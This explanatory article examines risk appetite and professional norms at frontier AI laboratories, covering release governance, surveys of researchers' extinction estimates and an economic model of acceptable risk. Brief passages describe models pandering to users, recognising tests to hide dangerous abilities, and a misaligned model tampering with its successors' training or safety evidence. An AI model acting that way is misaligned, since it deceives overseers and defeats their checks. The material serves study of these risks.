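# Risk appetite and professional norms among frontier AI researchers

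## What risk appetite and professional norms mean in a frontier AI laboratory

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a person or organisation is willing to take in pursuit of a goal. The term comes from corporate risk management, where boards use it to decide how boldly a firm should act. A frontier AI laboratory is one of the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Its staff are uncertain about harms that could reach far beyond the company, from criminal misuse of a product to, in the worst case some of them describe, the death of everyone. How much of that risk they accept depends partly on their own judgement and partly on professional norms, which are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how members of an occupation should act.

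### Who does the work and who can stop it

Researchers and engineers train the models. Safety staff test them for dangerous abilities and design safeguards, and managers decide which systems to train and which to release. These roles overlap, since much safety work is itself machine-learning research, but they carry different powers. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior safety post, SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the duties: modelling threats, testing what models can do, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. This work informs decisions about release, which others ultimately make.

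No one can start a large project alone. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In effect, whoever allocates the chips decides what the laboratory builds, and researchers with fewer chips can run only smaller experiments.

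Companies have published more about the later decision of whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets senior management, overseen by a board committee, approve or reject that advice. The committee can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

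Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision, and the officer's duties included approving some training runs as well as releases (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), but neither power lets it veto a release.

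Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management. The scores reflect published policies, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's internal practice may be better or worse. Ordinary engineers appear in these arrangements mainly as people who can report problems.

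Laboratory staff are also a minority of the people who answer surveys of "AI researchers". These surveys usually recruit people who have published at the large machine-learning conferences, most of whom work in universities, public institutes or companies that train no frontier models. Some laboratory staff publish little. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate how dangerous the people who build the most capable systems think their work is.

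### Appetite and tolerance

COSO, an American body that issues guidance on corporate control and risk, defines risk appetite as the amount of risk, on a broad level, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, as reproduced in CMSWire's *Do You Know the Difference Between Risk Tolerance and Risk Appetite*, covers both the amount and the type of risk an organisation will seek out or keep.

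Risk tolerance, as Stelling and colleagues use the term, is the limit beyond which a person or organisation will not accept more risk. They say a company should express this limit as a probability and a severity of harm. ISO defines the term more loosely, as a readiness to bear whatever risk remains after treatment. American aviation has a limit of the stricter kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would have one such failure every ten years on average, and an inspector could tell whether an aircraft design met the rule. None of the twelve AI companies had a policy that combined probability and severity in this way.

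A company can have a risk appetite without setting a risk tolerance. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic commits to explaining in published risk reports whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or releasing its models. The earlier commitment set a ceiling on risk, at least in form, but weighing risk against benefit does not do so by itself, since a large enough benefit could in principle justify almost any risk.

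ISO and COSO wrote for organisations. Airmic's *Risk Appetite Explained Guide*, from a British association of risk managers, also treats appetite as an inherent part of human decision-making, and the people inside a laboratory have appetites of their own. Suppose a company approves the release of a model that one of its engineers fears will help criminals break into hospital computers. The engineer may think the danger is more likely than management does. Or they may agree on the likelihood, say one in a thousand, and disagree about whether that is acceptable. Better testing could narrow the first disagreement, but it cannot settle how much danger to accept. A company may also hold back a model that the engineer would have shipped. The company's decision is therefore poor evidence of what its staff would accept, and staying in the job after losing the argument does not mean that the engineer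 endorsed the release.

### Whose loss it is

COSO illustrates a high risk appetite with a firm that buys natural resources from a volatile country, where a political leader's whim could wipe out the whole investment. The firm hopes to profit and is risking its own investment. Much of the vocabulary of risk appetite fits this kind of case best and only partly fits a frontier AI laboratory.

Even the word "risk" has different definitions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO's general standard, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A release that might make a company very rich but might also injure people outside it could look attractive under the general definition and unacceptable under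 the safety one. A laboratory's claim that it has weighed the risks can therefore mean different things, depending on which definition it used.

A researcher's choices can involve both personal and collective risk. Personal risk is possible loss to the researcher, such as income, career, health or life. Collective risk is possible loss to people who did not choose the activity, up to everyone alive. A researcher who helps release a dangerous model may suffer no loss, while one who refuses to work on it may lose a job without making anyone else noticeably safer. The two risks coincide only in a catastrophe that kills everyone, and even then the researcher had a say that other people lacked. A researcher's willingness to risk their own career or life therefore does not settle how much danger they may impose on others.

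### Norms and safety culture

Written rules govern part of this work. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied each have a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The European Union and California have begun to attach legal duties to these policies.

Other norms are unwritten. They determine how finished a safeguard must be before a team calls it ready, and whether colleagues admire someone who delays a launch or stop inviting her to meetings. New staff learn them by watching their colleagues. People who change employers take these habits with them, whereas a company's policy binds only that company. In medicine, a regulator can enforce norms by withdrawing a doctor's licence. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, so the norms of AI research depend largely on the opinion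 of colleagues and employers.

Safety culture means the habits, priorities and expectations that determine how an organisation treats danger in daily work. An engineer might see, the evening before a launch, a test result suggesting that the model can do something dangerous. If she can halt the launch herself, a false alarm delays the launch by a day. If only management or a board committee can halt it, as under OpenAI's framework, her warning has to reach them first, and the outcome depends on how the organisation passes bad news upward.

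Some companies have built channels for staff to raise concerns. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for their commitments to staff who speak up, which include anonymous reporting. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no promise against retaliation. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach its policy. Such channels suit suspected violations, but a concern about something that breaks no rule is harder to file and usually has to be raised in conversation. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, had the highest score for risk awareness (75%), partly because its framework provides for interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10%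 or less on that measure.

A laboratory's rewards are the hardest part of its culture to see from outside. Stelling and colleagues assessed culture through leaders' statements, risk awareness and openness to people who speak up, none of which covers promotions or bonuses. If a laboratory promotes people whose models ship on time, staff will conclude that meeting deadlines matters more than raising concerns, however good the reporting channel.

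### Where harm can arise in a model's life

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Laboratories make most of their decisions about risk during training, testing, internal use and release, which overlap in practice.

In training, a model first learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developers then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs they prefer. The problem of alignment is how to make an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend, and rewards don't always achieve this. Ziosi and colleagues describe language models that learned to pander to users at the expense of truth, because the training optimised for human approval. A sufficiently capable model could also be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI requires safeguards during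 the development of models that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, whether or not it plans to release them.

Safety staff test the model for dangerous abilities, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. Anthropic describes a danger that applies especially to this internal use: a model with unintended goals, used widely inside an AI company, could manipulate the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. Customers would not see this happening. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on release, and some researchers suspect that companies largely lack rules for deciding on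 internal use.

Releasing a model opens it to users, some of them malicious, and some forms of release are harder to undo than others. A laboratory that runs the model on its own computers can alter it or switch it off, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, cannot recall the copies.

Most harms that could follow from these stages would be limited. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Anthropic counts both existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems among the "catastrophic risks" its policy addresses.

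### When errors may not be small

Software engineers commonly work by trying something, seeing where it fails and fixing it. Laboratories that practise iterative deployment apply this habit to AI, releasing successive systems and improving the safeguards with each one. This is a sensible way to handle many failures, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Under plans that Anthropic published in 2024, an automated monitor or an outsider seeking a bounty finds the jailbreak, and staff patch it, retrain the filters and test them against it. The jailbreak may already have done some harm, but the next version is harder to jailbreak.

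The cycle depends on somebody noticing the failure while it can still be repaired. Stelling and colleagues observe that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harm would remove this feedback. Their examples are biological weapons developed with AI and a loss of control over autonomous systems. An engineer whose instincts come from years of fixable mistakes might get no warning that those instincts had become unsafe, because they would seem to keep working until a mistake could not be fixed.

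Whether AI research is in that position depends partly on whether small, visible failures come before the large ones, and early enough to learn from. It also depends on who should be allowed to run the experiment when people outside the laboratory would bear most of the loss. Both issues bear on the central question about the profession, which is whether norms that work when errors are small and reversible still work when errors may be large or irreversible.

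## How dangerous AI researchers think their work is

Two research groups have each surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the dangers of their field, with results that look contradictory. AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. University College London (UCL) asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI, and about 3% of them described that kind of catastrophe. Most respondents to both groups' surveys probably worked outside the frontier laboratories. Some laboratory staff have publicly given their own probability estimates, and several are much higher than those medians.

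### Asking for a probability

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022, found about 20,000, and offered $50 for taking part. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses.

Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They later asked each respondent one of three randomly chosen questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

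| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

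The last three rows cover more than extinction because they include the word "disempowerment". A future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them would also count. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. The share may be low, since some of them wrote in other outcomes. People often drop this qualification when they retell the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

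In the table, the loss-of-control question has a higher median than the broader question, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than the catastrophe itself. The difference in responses is small, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% to the loss-of-control question and 47% to the broader one. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so when close to half of them answer 10% or above, a shift of a few percentage points in that share can move the median from 5% to 10%.

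The newest AI Impacts results appeared in September 2026 but come from answers given in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the broad question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double that of the year before. But across all three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Either researchers had become somewhat more worried or somewhat more of the worried ones had replied, but the typical researcher had probably not become twice as worried.

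The mean in December 2024 was 18.3%, nearly twice the median. The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. About a quarter of the respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 25% or more, which accounts for much of the gap. Journalists sometimes confuse the two measures, as when IFLScience reported the 5% median from 2023 as the "mean prediction".

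Neither figure shows a consensus. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Asking what worries them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL wanted researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on an online repository since 2020, offering no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

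The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while 3.4% mentioned existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mostly in how people use it.

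The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%), which the AI Impacts questions would have included. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more researchers worried about control or alignment than named existential risk. The three categories together come to at most 8.4%, if no answer received two of these labels, so under any reasonable count, catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is the main worry of fewer than one researcher in ten.

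The two headline findings are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity's control over its future this century may also know that criminals already use it to defraud pensioners. She would answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "fraud" to UCL. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order as the UCL respondents. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

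Cybernews, a technology news site, found both patterns in a much smaller poll of 103 researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but that the largest group, 37.9%, chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. The percentages are rough because the poll had so few respondents.

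The two sets of answers are logically compatible, but if half of all AI researchers seriously believed that their field had a one-in-ten chance of ending human civilisation, one might expect more of them to mention it when asked what worried them most. Many probably had no estimate until AI Impacts requested one. In 2023 only 10.3% of its respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Yet further thought does not seem to dispel the worry, since people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

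Researchers also disagree about whether AI will ever be powerful enough to pose such a threat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were five times as likely to complain of hype. When AI Impacts asked about good and bad long-run outcomes, it told respondents to assume that machines would surpass humans at every task, so their answers do not reflect doubts about whether that will happen.

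### How far to trust the numbers

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides how unsure the researchers are. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and their results give good reason to treat the forecasts with caution. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than humans by 2047. Other respondents, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116, nearly seventy years later, although being able to do every task would seem to include being able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much.

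Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with members of the public who had been to college. Some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their estimates of existential risk from AI in the same "1-in-X" form. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is persuasive about what respondents meant, but it does not show that they would still answer 5% if they first compared the risk with lightning strikes or plane crashes.

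The definition of the bad outcome varies too. In 2022, Karger's team also asked AI experts for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 3%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a broader definition, reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current practice continued. More than a million deaths would count as catastrophic, and so would a financial loss of over $100 billion, even if nobody died.

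The other main doubt concerns non-response bias, which arises when people who ignore a survey would have answered differently from those who take part. Roughly 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more willing to respond than others.

Grace thinks this explains little of the result. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. She also checked the answers of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about it. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

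This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5% median. It is less useful for defending the mean, which a modest surplus of very worried people could raise, and it can't show what the majority who didn't reply think. AI Impacts compared people who replied with those who didn't on traits it could look up. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, but those who did reply gave higher estimates of risk. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, probably by small amounts.

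The UCL survey has the same problem, possibly worse. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed represent about 4% of the people they invited, and they assume some self-selection. Someone annoyed by talk of extinction might have responded in order to say so, just as someone frightened by it might have responded to the AI Impacts survey.

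The surveys are good evidence that more than a fringe of AI researchers take the possibility of an extreme catastrophe seriously, but much weaker evidence for any particular number. All except the small Cybernews poll and the late 2025 consultation are also old by the standards of the field. Even the AI Impacts results published in September 2026 came from answers that were nearly two years old.

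### What laboratory staff have said

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects researchers at frontier laboratories to be underrepresented in its latest survey. The UCL team heard from industry researchers, and Karanam found that about the same proportion of them named existential risk as did university researchers. But "industry" covers far more than the handful of companies building the most capable systems. Most of the evidence about researchers at those companies comes from individuals who chose to speak.

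Many AI researchers described the dangers of their work in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported his account of what the staff believe. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary at the top changes the period to "this decade", which would end in little more than three years.

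*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several other estimates, which came with different conditions. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. At a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's minimum of 10% in ten years amounts to about 1% a year, and Williams's estimate to about 33% a year. Williams was also assuming that nobody intervenes, so his estimate is partly a warning about what he wants governments and companies to prevent.

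Some prominent researchers avoid precise claims about the danger. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate that probability (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

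The popularity of 10% deserves some suspicion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the broad AI Impacts question, and that their answers varied much less than those of the human researchers. The models may simply have learned a figure that was already common in writing about AI. Researchers read much of the same material, and some may answer "10%" to say that the danger is real and serious without claiming that disaster is likely.

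Palisade Research, a non-profit, has collected longer accounts from insiders on frominside.ai. It filmed interviews with 22 people and at first published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of what she said, because a laboratory pays her salary.

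Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, the people who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12 had worked for Anthropic, so the series shows little about opinion there. Many people presumably join a safety team because they already think AI is dangerous, and better recruitment of safety staff could not remove that bias.

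The interviews show that people with inside knowledge of the laboratories hold these beliefs, and that some will defend them at length on camera, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

### Researchers who find the warnings overblown

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction have less reason to say so publicly. An engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated will probably keep working, which newspapers won't report. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts who warned that AI could kill everyone, but readers can't tell from such a list whether most of their colleagues agree or only a small minority.

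Coxon gives some evidence that the companies differ. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". He meant this as a criticism of OpenAI, but it also suggests that many of his former colleagues there were less alarmed than he was. They might say they understood the argument and found it weak.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has been the most prominent sceptic among people who have run research at a large AI company. TVW reports that he thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He is more afraid that a few organisations will control AI and, through it, most of the information people receive. Other sceptics in the same report think that talk of doomsday distracts from harms AI is already causing, and could lead to rules that protect the largest companies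 from smaller competitors.

The surveys suggest that such views are common in the wider field. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and 7% of them named hype as their main concern, compared with 4% of other researchers. One respondent said they had no worries because AI is "just a software". Another dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence but feared people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

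A sceptic about catastrophic risk may accept that AI can do harm but think that present methods will stop short of the abilities a catastrophe would require. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Progress since then has made this position harder to defend. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, describes how hard it has become to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not manage soon.

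Many still have doubts, however. In the Cybernews poll that same month, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Part of that disagreement must come from how people define AGI. A researcher who thinks it has already arrived without a catastrophe may also have a different reason to be calm.

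Professional habit also affects what researchers are willing to say. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces the caution of academics to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. Academics learned to emphasise rigorous results and avoid predictions. Those who decline to discuss extinction may therefore do so because they think it unlikely, or because they think a serious scientist should not speculate about it.

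### From a probability to a willingness to take the risk

We can't tell how fast someone wants AI to develop from how dangerous they think it is. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a faster one. But 51% of respondents also gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. If both results hold for the same population, at least 14% of researchers think the risk is 10% or more and would still be most optimistic if AI advanced at its current pace or faster.

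Some researchers may accept a large risk in exchange for new medicines and greater wealth. Others may believe that slowing down would delay those benefits without making the technology safer. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, but this doesn't show how large a chance of disaster they would accept.

The danger from AI as a whole also differs from the danger that one laboratory employee's work adds. Hubinger's 10% covers the actions of every company and government. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. On his account, an estimate of at least 10% is compatible with thinking that his own work makes the world safer. A colleague who put the overall risk at 1% but thought her project was increasing it might have more reason to quit.

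Some researchers do not seem to have connected their forecasts to their own choices. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions people who say that AI will surely surpass humans in every cognitive task soon, but who otherwise seem to live as they did before. Their forecast may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that they have thought about the consequences and decided to accept them.

The AI Impacts extinction questions cover only how likely researchers think the catastrophe is. To learn about their risk tolerance, a survey team would have to ask at what probability of catastrophe they would want the work to stop.

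## Why researchers who fear the technology keep building it

In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). These reasons explain their behaviour but do not by themselves justify it. People also do dangerous work because it pays well or because they find it irresistible.

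Researchers who fear the technology also argue that they are right to build it. Some say the benefits are worth the danger, or that nobody can learn to make AI safe without building it. Others say that somebody less careful would otherwise take the lead, or that their own work makes a catastrophe less likely.

### The benefits are worth the danger

Anthropic told Ghaffary that AI will bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" (*Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). According to a commentary carried by NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" as high as 25%, but also promises a world without poverty or disease. In these statements, neither Anthropic nor Amodei says how much risk the benefits would justify.

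In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out what that limit would depend on. He imagines a planner who cares about everyone equally and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10%, but there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones says he made up the 1%.

If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, then after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner multiplies the chance of survival by the utility of the new level of consumption, utility being economists' measure of how well off people are, and picks the T that gives the largest product. The best stopping point comes when

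u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten. Six is less than ten, so the planner switches the AI on. As people grow richer, each year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and the planner stops using the AI when the multiple reaches ten.

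How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer.

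When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It starts at 6, reaches 6.5 when consumption doubles, and can never exceed 7. The planner now stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%. The results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2%, the right side of the equation falls to five, below today's value of six, and the planner never switches the AI on in any of these cases.

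In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption would still grow by 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for each benefit.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
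| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% limit depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function. At γ = 2, infinite wealth raises utility from 6 to 7, so if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, a planner should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. In Jones's baseline, ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

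Including longer lives raises the limits because added years do not lose value as extra consumption does. The last column assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is well above the limits for wealth alone at γ = 2 or 3, but could fall below the limits that include longer lives. A researcher who accepts that estimate and still thinks the benefits justify the risk needs to be confident that AI will extend lives through medicine, since greater wealth would not be enough unless utility is close to logarithmic.

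Jones also tried giving future people more weight. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable extinction risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not change life expectancy, but rose from about 30% to 91% if AI halved the death rate. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives increase that total enormously. Many people would take a recommendation to accept a 91% chance of extinction as evidence against adding up welfare this way.

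The most important omission, which Jones acknowledges, is the option to delay. His planner chooses between this AI now and no such AI, whereas a real society could wait and make it safer. In the scenario with longer lives, about 0.5% of the population would die in each year of waiting whom better medicine would have saved. If a year's safety research cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, waiting would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. This rough comparison leaves out the consumption lost by waiting, but it shows that large benefits can justify building AI eventually without justifying the present speed.

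### Whether a favourable sum gives anyone the right

Jones's planner acts for all of humanity, while a laboratory's managers answer to investors and a board. Even if the calculation favours building, that alone does not entitle the managers to impose the risk on everyone else. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient and still need the patient's consent.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, defended AI developers in an interview with Yascha Mounk (*Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*). He regards them as an exaggerated version of everyone else, excited and frightened by technology but willing to go ahead. "We do accept technological risk," he said, and without that willingness people would still live in caves. The defence has some force, because no society has asked for unanimous consent to railways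 or electricity. Holding AI back also harms people, including those who will die of diseases it might have cured, and nobody has asked for their consent either.

But extinction would leave no survivors to change the rules, as the survivors of a railway crash could. The people affected also have different interests. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be readier to gamble. Under his formula, at γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should want the AI kept off. Someone who consumes half as much would want it on, because she values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, well below the cutoff of five. A company can't settle by calculation which of them should prevail.

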